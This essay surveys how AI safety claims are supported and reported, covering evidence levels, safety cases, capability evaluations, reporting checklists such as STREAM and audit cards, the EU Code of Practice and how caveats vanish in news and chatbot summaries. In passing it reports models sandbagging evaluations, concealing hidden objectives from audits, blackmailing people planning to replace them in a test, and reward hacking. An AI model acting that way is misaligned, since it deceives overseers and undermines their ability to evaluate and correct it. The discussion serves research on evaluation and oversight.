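One of Li's examples is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that supposedly discovered 43 new materials. After a correction and further discussion among scientists, Li credits A-Lab with demonstrating an automated workflow for proposing, making and characterising target compounds. The robots did real experiments, but these alone couldn't justify the word "discovered", because whether any of the materials are new depends on identifying them correctly and checking them against existing databases.

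### Directness and a claim template

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, use a different scheme to sort research on world models, which are learned models that predict what will happen if a robot, car or other agent takes a certain action. They classify each result by how directly it tests the world model:

- E1 evidence tests the world model itself, or isolates what it contributes.
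- E2 evidence tests a neighbouring component, such as a controller.
- E3 evidence tests the whole system without isolating the world model's contribution.
- E4 evidence is background, such as a review or a general explanation.

They also record whether the result concerns the model's predictions, the plans based on those predictions, the system's behaviour, or its operation over time, including monitoring and updates.

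Less direct evidence isn't necessarily worse. Suppose a warehouse robot works for a month without hitting anyone. This is evidence about its behaviour, and it is more relevant to safety than a collision-prediction score. But it is only E3 evidence about the robot's world model, because its emergency brake may have prevented collisions.

Wang and colleagues summarise each study with a template that has four fields:

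- the operating assumptions and the version of the system;
- what the method changed;
- the metric and the test cases;
- the furthest level at which the study demonstrated a consequence.

If a field is empty, they mark the claim as incomplete and don't guess what belongs there.

### One safety finding under both schemes

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often after training on good behaviour in invented dilemmas, with the ethical reasons explained. This finding is a good test case for the two schemes. Someone might summarise it as "Explaining ethics to Claude makes it safe."

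| Scheme | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Li | "In Anthropic's own experiments, training Claude Sonnet 4 on good behaviour with the reasons explained reduced misbehaviour in constructed scenarios. This does not establish that the training reduces misbehaviour in other models or in real workplaces." |
| Wang and colleagues | "For Claude Sonnet 4 in constructed scenarios, the training changed how often the model misbehaved, as measured by its average misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's tests (22% before, about 3% after). The furthest demonstrated consequence is at the level of behaviour." |

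Both schemes rule out the broad summary, but they prevent different mistakes. The template requires the writer to name the version and the metric, which a writer could leave out under Li's scheme. Li's scheme requires a non-claim and makes independent replication a separate level, while the template has no field for who ran the experiment. Neither sentence mentions that training on similar dilemmas failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A careful writer would add this under either scheme, since Li counts negative evidence as part of support and Wang and colleagues want strong claims to state the remaining failure modes.

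The finding also shows how hard the schemes are to apply outside the fields they were designed for. On Li's scale, it could be L2 because it comes from a controlled experiment on the model. If the claim is about agents in real companies, the scenarios only simulate a company, which suggests L1. The researchers also deliberately changed the training, which is part of what L4 requires. Li expects each field to define the levels for itself, and until safety researchers do, two of them can't be expected to choose the same level for this finding.

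Wang and colleagues' directness classes also need to be adapted. If we apply them literally, the finding is background evidence because it doesn't involve a world model. If we substitute the training for the world model, the finding is direct evidence.

### An evidence gate for AI pilots

In a November preprint, *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a rule for decisions rather than wording. A company that has run a pilot can expand it only if the evidence covers the larger use. For safeguards, the company has to get this evidence by planting attempts in live operation and counting how many the safeguard catches, much as a developer might plant known examples to test its monitors.

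In Srivastava's invented example, an AI system recommends refunds and staff check them. The pilot handles 300 cases a day, and the company wants to expand to 1,644. One case in 100 is an unsafe attempt, and each one that gets through costs $200. The company will accept an expected loss of up to $300,000 a year, where

expected loss = 365 × cases per day × share unsafe × (1 − share stopped) × cost per case.

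At 300 cases a day, the pilot would stay within the limit even if staff stopped no unsafe attempts, because the expected loss would be $219,000. At 1,644 cases a day, that loss would be about $1.2 million, and the company would have to stop 75% of unsafe attempts to stay within the limit.

If the company plants 59 unsafe attempts during the pilot and staff catch all of them, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 95% on the detection rate. That is well above the required 75%, but the verdict is still to extend the pilot.

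Staff can check 600 cases a day, which covers every case during the pilot but would cover only 36% after the expansion. Srivastava's plan assumes that staff catch 85% of the unsafe attempts they check, so after the expansion they would stop about 31% of all unsafe attempts. The 59 detections are good evidence that staff recognise unsafe refunds when they check them, but not that they would check enough of them after the expansion.

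The company can carry pilot evidence over to a larger use, but it has to state and test an assumption about how much worse the safeguard might perform there. It expresses this as a ratio. The credited detection rate is

min(planned rate, lower bound from the test) × ratio.

With a planned rate of 85% and a ratio of 0.85, the company gets credit for about 72%. The verdict changes with the number of checks and the source of the evidence:

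| Checks per day | Where staff caught 59 of 59 | Expected yearly loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | In the pilot | Not calculated | Extend the pilot |
| 600 | At 1,644 cases a day | $827,820 | Redesign |
| 1,451 | In the pilot, carried over with a ratio of 0.85 | $434,826 | Extend the pilot |
| 1,451 | At 1,644 cases a day | $299,774 | Expand |

With 600 checks, better evidence leads to a less favourable verdict. The pilot leaves open whether the safeguard is adequate at the larger scale, and the full-scale test shows that it isn't. The verdict in the last row holds only if the system also passes separate checks on its other risks and its value to the company.

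The gate has a strict test for detection but requires no evidence for the other inputs. If 2% of cases were unsafe instead of 1%, the company would have to stop 87.5% of them, which it couldn't do with an 85% detection rate even if staff checked every case. The planted attempts provide no evidence about how common unsafe cases are, because the company chose how many to plant.

All three proposals are new and have had little testing. Li presents a conceptual framework without new scientific results. Wang and colleagues have used their scheme to organise 163 works, all from research on world models. Srivastava has tested the software that applies the rules only on invented cases, and warns that the thresholds need checking in real organisations. It's also unclear how consistently people would apply such rules. When Joshi and colleagues had language models rate the strength of interpretability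 claims on only three causal levels, the ratings often disagreed.

### How a safety case joins evidence

These rules mostly deal with one claim at a time, but a decision to release a model depends on many. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the model cannot help an untrained person make a virus". The evidence can be test results, expert opinion, formal proofs or data from real use. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

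People can easily overlook the argument, because evidence often seems to speak for itself. But each step from one tier of evidence to another depends on a premise that the evidence itself doesn't establish. A safety case for the claim about viruses might need these:

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| From the model's benchmark scores to what people can do with it | Users can't get much more out of the model than the testers did |
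| From a trial with novices to real attackers | Attackers don't have more skill, time or better tools than the participants |
| From tests of the safeguards to real use | Attackers won't find a way around them that the testers missed |
| From the tested version to the released one | Later changes haven't made the model more capable or its safeguards weaker |
| From a quiet first month to continued safety | The developer would have noticed misuse |

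If a conclusion depends on five premises, and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A case can therefore be much weaker than any of its parts. Separate lines of evidence can make a case stronger than any one of them. If either of two arguments would be enough on its own, and each has an independent 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But the two arguments may share a premise, such as that the model did not deliberately underperform in the tests, and both could fail if that premise is false.

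Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where they work better than they do for AI. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, list the ways it could fail, and usually don't have to revise the safety case much until the design changes. AI developers, however, discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues add that a company may build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice. The fourth premise in the table could then become false without anyone at the first company knowing.

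### "If the tests didn't show it, the model can't do it"

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines two premises that safety cases often rely on. One is that a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it hasn't shown in tests.

A successful test puts a lower limit on what a model can do, but a failed test doesn't set an upper limit, because the model might succeed with better instructions, better tools or further training. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of security flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. These results and the model are old, but tests can underestimate newer models in the same way.

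For misuse, a developer can rely on the weaker premise that attackers won't get more out of the model than the testers did. This could be true even if the model has abilities that nobody has found. Testers have an advantage over attackers because they can work with versions that have no safety training, or train the model further on dangerous tasks. But they lose this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that define it. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that testers can match the resources of a hostile state.

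The weaker premise isn't enough if the danger comes from the model itself, since a misaligned model might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out. It might also fail tests on purpose. Further training can sometimes recover hidden abilities, but only where humans have examples of the right answers to train on.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish upper limits on a model's abilities. That is right if an upper limit means a guarantee, but a model's failures are still evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, especially if it fails at much easier tasks.

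### "Warning signs will come first"

The other premise is about future models. Developers often assume that a less dangerous ability will appear before a dangerous one, which would give them time to prepare. If tests don't find that earlier ability, developers treat a somewhat larger model as safe to train.

This can fail even when the warning sign comes first. Suppose a developer tests its models each time it quadruples the computing power used in training, at 1, 4 and 16 units. If the warning sign appears at 5 units and the dangerous ability at 10, the test at 4 finds neither and the test at 16 finds both. More frequent tests would solve this unless the two abilities appear together, which could happen if both depend on the same underlying improvement, such as better planning. A new training method or better supporting software could also produce a jump in ability without any increase in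 computing power.

Barnett and Thiergart think a missed warning matters less for misuse, because the developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. With a misaligned model, the harm could happen during training or internal use. In the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, for example, the main model involved was one that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

### Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons

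Both premises matter for a judgement in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Successful tests can support the statement about uplift because it is a claim that an ability is present. The judgement about the threshold is a claim that a greater ability is absent. It is also normative, because someone had to decide how much help counts as crossing the threshold. Each tier of evidence could contribute to such a judgement, but only with a further premise.

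| Tier | What it could show | What "not crossed" would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Whether the model can answer questions about known biology and chemistry | Low scores reflect the model's limits and not poor testing |
| Constructed tasks, with experts judging the results | Whether the model can produce a workable new design | The testers got as much out of the model as a well-resourced attacker would |
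| Trials with people | How much more participants achieve with the model | The participants and tasks resemble a real weapons project |
| Real conversations and incidents | Whether anyone has been caught trying | The developer would detect a serious attempt |

None of these measures the outcome directly, because nobody can ethically run a trial in which people try to build a new weapon. High benchmark scores are also inconclusive, since answering questions about known biology doesn't require inventing anything. The Active Site trial provides little evidence here because it tested novices with mid-2025 models. The conclusion therefore depends largely on experts' judgment of how far a model's performance on substitute tasks would carry over to a real project.

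The two statements in the card also make it harder to defend the premise that testers would have found the ability if the model had it. Anthropic thinks the model would significantly help well-resourced groups, which are the attackers most likely to get more out of a model than its testers did. The judgement may still be correct. But unless Anthropic can show that its testers would have found the ability, the evidence supports "we did not find that the model can do this" better than "the model cannot do this".

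### Claims that behaviour can't verify

Some claims are even harder to establish because the model could hide the evidence. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that laws and guidelines increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape its developer's control. Developers mostly respond with tests of what the model does, but a model that hides an objective throughout the tests produces the same results as a model without one.

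Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. If a model without a hidden objective always passes an audit,

odds of a hidden objective after a pass = odds before × chance that a model with one would pass.

If a model with a hidden objective can always conceal it, passing audits doesn't change the odds that it has one. If audits catch such a model 30% of the time, a single pass reduces the odds by 30%, and ten independent passes reduce them by 97%. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence against imperfectly concealed objectives. But nobody knows the detection rate for objectives that arise in ordinary training, and repeated audits aren't independent if a model that fools one would fool the next.

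Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if outsiders can't reproduce the check behind it, or if its evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as that a model's bias is within certain limits or that it has a certain ability.

It is less clear how far governments demand proof of absence. Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, but checked only four against the original legal texts. They also acknowledge that a company may be able to comply by documenting its processes or vouching for itself. They compare the model access they think is needed to produce the required evidence with the access independent evaluators usually have, and that comparison is partly a matter of judgement.

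Seth and Sankarapu propose that evaluators add evidence from a model's internals. In a pilot, a developer would provide a probe, an activation patching result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an independent evaluator would try to reproduce them. Agreement between the three methods would be more convincing than any one of them, although all three could miss the same thing. The pilot is limited to behaviour that an evaluator can check on new examples, such as refusing to help make a biological weapon. It would therefore test the methods, but wouldn't directly establish that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability isn't mature enough to establish this, and say that governments should ask for narrower claims if the methods can't be made reliable.

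Critics can reply that someone still has to decide whether to release a finished model. The developer can't wait years for better methods, and withholding a useful model deprives people of its benefits. Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices without proof that they will never fail. Seth and Sankarapu respond that engineers know much more about how those products fail than about how AI models fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products operate in.

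Both sides can be right, because a decision doesn't always depend on the claim that nobody can verify. Under GRADE, a panel can make a strong recommendation while stating that the evidence is weak, and a regulator could approve a limited use while stating that hidden objectives haven't been ruled out. Suppose an AI agent can draft payments but a person has to approve each one. The company then needs evidence that the agent can't bypass this approval and that the person would notice a bad payment. It can test the barrier by trying to break through it, and test the person by planting errors. The decision still isn't easy, because barriers can fail, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But a company can inspect and repair a barrier in ways that aren't yet possible with a model's objectives.

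## How limits are reported and how they get lost

Most people who rely on a safety claim never see the experiment behind it. They read the developer's report, a news story about the report, or a summary that a language model wrote. Each version is usually shorter than the last, and whoever shortens it decides which conditions to leave out.

### What reports should state

STREAM is a checklist for the part of a model report that covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set them out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

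| Group | A question the report should answer |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability? |
| Construction and grading | How many questions does the test have, and how does the developer score them? |
| Elicitation | Which exact version did the developer test, and which safeguards were active? |
| Performance | How uncertain is the score, and how many runs does it rest on? |
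| Baseline | How well do human experts do on the same test? |
| Interpretation | What result would have shown the conclusion to be wrong? |

At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any single benchmark, because some are only for tests that people grade, others are only for tests that a model grades, and the baseline questions come in two versions.

The questions about what would change the developer's mind are especially useful for judging a claim. Suppose a developer reports a score of 44% on a virology test and concludes that the model can't help anyone make a weapon. If the developer adds that a score above 60% would have reversed this conclusion, readers can argue about whether 60% is the right threshold and apply it to the next model. Without a stated threshold, the developer could draw the same conclusion from a score of 60% or 80%.

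McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave out details that are too dangerous to publish, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. By design, the checklist grades only how fully a report describes a test, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer describes it well.

STREAM mostly concerns the test itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting format for evaluations of all kinds that adds more about the people who ran the test. Evaluators describe who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations. An outside team that finds nothing dangerous after five days with a model whose safeguards it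 couldn't switch off has much weaker evidence of safety than a team that finds nothing after three months with full access. Readers can only tell the two findings apart if the reports state how much time and access each team had.

Audit cards also include "obsolescence criteria", changes that would put the result out of date, such as substantial further training. These would help with a weakness of safety cases, where a claim about the tested version can become false without anyone noticing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further by linking the written report to records of individual test runs and to information about how each benchmark was built.

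### The EU's Code of Practice

None of these proposals has legal force. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer. Developers don't have to sign it, but those who do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may also show compliance in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026 and can include recalling a model.

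The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models that could pose risks to society as a whole. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the chapter requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, reduce the risk that the model deceives them, and match the capabilities of people who might misuse it. These requirements bear directly on the assumption, common in safety cases, that attackers won't get more out of a model than the testers did.

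According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers must bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, for example to the model's activations. A developer can skip this step if the model has already proven comparably safe, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

METR's (2025) outline of a safety framework based on the Code lists internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as scientific standards for evaluations, but not construct validity. Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as part of external validity, so by their definition a test of the wrong property fails the external validity standard. If the two are treated as separate, a repeatable test of the wrong property could pass.

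The main reporting duty for developers who sign the Code is to send a regulator, the EU's AI Office, a report on the model before release. They only have to publish a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The fullest account of a test's limits may therefore never reach the people who read about its results.

### Weaker claims for evidence nobody outside can review

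Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to tie the strength of a claim to how much outsiders can check. Authors would submit a list of every safety claim in their paper. For each claim, they would give the scope statement, the materials needed to check it, any uncertainty that limited access creates, and one of three disclosure tiers.

| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
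|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with the prompts, code and scoring rules | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved independent auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Context and description, but not a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

They illustrate this with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B, which makes one claim in each tier. The public claim is that extra training raised the model's refusal rate on a published test from 71% to 94%. The controlled claim is that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts about weapons. The restricted claim is that 90 days of monitoring showed no increase in incidents, and the paper labels it as context, not as a reason for release.

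One objection to requiring reproducible evidence at NeurIPS is that the most important evidence is also the most dangerous to share. For example, a set of prompts that reliably gets a model to help with a pathogen would be useful to an attacker. Under such a requirement, researchers would have to publish hazardous material or keep their most valuable work out of the conference.

Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that only the public tier requires publication. Medical ethics boards already review confidential patient data, and security researchers disclose software flaws privately before they announce them. Safety evidence could go through a similar review. If that is impossible, whoever makes the claim should narrow it.

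This answers the worry about publication. But under the rule, a claim backed by excellent evidence that outsiders can't see would still count for no more than a claim backed by poor evidence. That seems right to me as a rule for readers, who can't tell the two apart, although it could discourage developers from collecting evidence they can't share.

The rule would also cover only some of the documents that have the problem. In the first year, it would only add questions to the authors' checklist. A pilot panel of five to seven reviewers would then handle at most five papers per conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues' example from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment with key sections redacted. The rule wouldn't have applied to either, because neither was a conference paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect AI companies to keep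 submitting important work because peer review gives it legitimacy, but that may be true only of research papers and not of system cards.

### What published reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each part of an audit card, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86. The reports covered limitations better than most other parts. Eighteen mentioned some limitations, and eight discussed them comprehensively. But only seven reports included any information about the evaluators' access and resources, and only three included any about how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

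*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least part of the information, but no single report came close to that. On their best benchmarks, o3 scored 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Claude Opus 4 scored 11 of 23 and Gemini scored 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which its conclusions would be false.

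All three reports came out before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed, so other reports from the time were probably worse. The three graders had helped write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any disagreements before finalizing the scores.

An omitted detail can hide a change in a model's abilities. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. A reader could reasonably conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder version, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended format, which hadn't been published when OpenAI wrote its report, but it could have warned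 that scores on the easier format might be close to their ceiling.

A missing baseline can be just as misleading. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison favours Gemini.)

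### A study of 412 claims

*From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers a much larger set of documents. Mahule took 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same benchmarks. Mahule then graded how verifiable each claim was on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy.

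| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims were the least verifiable. The documents gave readers no way to check about three-quarters of them, though those claims could still be true. The sample consists of model cards from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, not system cards from leading developers. The people who write these model cards range from large companies to hobbyists.

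The 95% interval for the 38.1% runs from 33.5% to 42.8%, which is about what 412 independent claims would give. But the claims come from 92 documents, an average of about 4.5 each, and an author who supports one claim carefully probably supports the others carefully too. If claims in the same document had a correlation of 0.3, the 412 claims would be about as informative as 200 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 31% to 45%, which would still clearly support the broad finding.

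### Do the results support the conclusions?

A report can describe its tests well and still not explain why the results mean that a model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that this is usual. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. On three of the report's four biology tests, o3 matched or beat the human experts, and on the fourth it scored close to the maximum. OpenAI didn't explain why these results meant that o3 couldn't yet give novices this help, or what results would have shown that it could.

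OpenAI's conclusion may still have been correct. In the Active Site trial, people with access to models that beat experts on benchmarks did not do detectably better in the laboratory. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post defends the companies' high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that tests that don't require long-term memory or continuous learning are a poor guide to real usefulness. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI should have made it in its report, where others could check it.

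Stein-Perlman also thinks that companies underestimate their models because they test them badly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on a set of research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman describes his examples of poor testing as cherry-picked, so they show that large underestimates happen but not how often.

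His most telling example is in a footnote. In its Sonnet 3.7 report, Anthropic said that one of its biology benchmarks was saturated and that it no longer considered the benchmark valid for ruling out danger. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic neither repeated this warning nor mentioned having given it.

At least one later report did better on this point. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that its autonomy tests were saturated and could no longer rule out the next danger level. The warning was about autonomy, not biology, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has fixed the original problem.

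### How a 92% success rate lost its conditions

In OpenAI's deployment simulation study, simulation correctly predicted in 92% of cases whether a behaviour would become more or less common. This result can be traced from the appendix of a paper to a news summary.

| Where the result appears | What it says | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, appendix | Right in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 20 of 27 cases overall | Nothing |
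| Paper, main results | 92% for changes of at least 1.5-fold, on the categories that Challenging Prompts also covers | The number of cases and the overall result |
| Paper, opening figure (June version) | "92% (12/13)" for categories with large changes | The restriction to disallowed content and the overall result |
| OpenAI's post | Substantially better than the baselines for changes of at least 1.5-fold, with no percentage in the text | The number of cases and the restriction to disallowed content |
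| The Decoder, article | 92% for categories whose frequency "shifted significantly" | The 1.5-fold limit, the number of cases and the restriction |
| The Decoder, key points | "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time" in tests with GPT-5 models | Every condition except the model series |

The condition about large changes was the last to be dropped. Williams and colleagues put it in the same sentence as the percentage and, in their June version, beside the bar in the chart. OpenAI kept it in its post. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* kept it in the body text, though "significantly" is vaguer than "at least 1.5-fold" and some readers will take it to mean statistically significant. It was missing only from the list of key points at the top of the page, the part busy readers are most likely to see.

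Because the key points omit this limit, someone who reads only them would expect simulation to get about nine in ten changes right, but overall it got about three in four.

The key points also say the simulation "uncovered hidden misbehavior", but the researchers found only that their audit would have caught calculator hacking if they had run it before the release of GPT-5.1. The article itself gets this right. It is also clearer than OpenAI's post about when the researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The post calls the forecasts pre-registered, which readers may take to mean that OpenAI fixed them before the model's release. The article explains that the researchers fixed them before looking at real usage data.

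### The blackmail study in the news

Anthropic's agentic misalignment result was widely publicized before the study existed. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 mentioned that, in a test, Claude had blackmailed people who planned to replace it. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post saw the publicity, looked for the details, and found only a few lines. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic presumably hadn't expected the result to attract so much attention. At that stage, even a careful journalist could report few of the test's conditions.

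Anthropic published the full study in June and stated its main limits. Nolan's news report, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gave rates for only five of the 16 models and called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest. It left out three models that had rates of 12% or less in an adapted version of the scenario, according to the news site iAfrica.

"Up to 96%" is accurate but gives only the top of the range. Because 79% looks like the bottom, readers would conclude that every leading model usually resorts to blackmail in this scenario.

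### When a language model writes the summary

Many people now learn about research from chatbot summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that were broader in the summary. Changing "the drug reduced pain in these patients" to "the drug reduces pain" would count, because the claim is no longer limited to the patients in the study.

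Most of the models overgeneralised in their summaries, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so at rates between 26% and 73%. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

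Their abstract describes this odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely", which treats it as a ratio of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues made the same mistake with their odds ratio for novices. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, less than three times the human rate. The difference is still large, but the example shows that even researchers who study overstatement can overstate a result.

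The study tested models from early 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced, and it used scientific papers, not system cards. The results are decent evidence that language models of that period tended to drop conditions from research findings, but they don't provide an error rate for current chatbots summarising safety reports.

### Keeping the condition in the sentence

The simplest way to keep a caveat from getting lost is to put it in the sentence that states the result. A limitations section is easy to skip, and a journalist or chatbot that quotes one sentence from the abstract will leave the limitations out. Specific conditions work better than hedging words, because a hurried reader can miss the "may" in "may encode" more easily than "in 12 of 13 cases".

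The abstract of Williams and colleagues' paper shows what this would involve. It states that deployment simulation "outperforms baselines based on adversarially selected production data". This is true of the comparison with Challenging Prompts, but the abstract doesn't mention the other baseline, which simulation failed to beat. A scoped version might read:

- "For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation forecast the rates of six out of nine kinds of disallowed content more accurately than a set of difficult prompts, but over all 20 behaviours it was no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue."

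The new sentence is longer, but it names the model, gives the number of cases and puts the failed comparison next to the successful one. Someone could still quote only the first half, but that half includes "six out of nine", so few readers would take it as a general rule.

The 92% figure could be restated in the same way: "Across three releases, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content, and 20 of 27 changes of any size." The counts show how small the sample is, and giving both results stops readers from applying the 92% figure to changes of every size.

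Some information about the test takes only a few more sentences to report. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes that academic papers name the exact model version, the level of capability they are testing, and whether any reasoning mode was on, and estimates that this would take about two sentences. STREAM's falsification condition would often take one more sentence, such as "We would withdraw this conclusion if novices with the model completed the task twice as often as novices without it." Li's paired non-claim, which names a stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support, is similarly short.

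Developers should also write a careful one-sentence summary of each main result. If a company publishes a system card of several hundred pages without these summaries, someone else will write them, probably in a hurry. The company can't fit every caveat into one sentence, so it has to choose the one that would most change what a reader does. For the 92% figure, that caveat is that nobody knows the size of the change before release.
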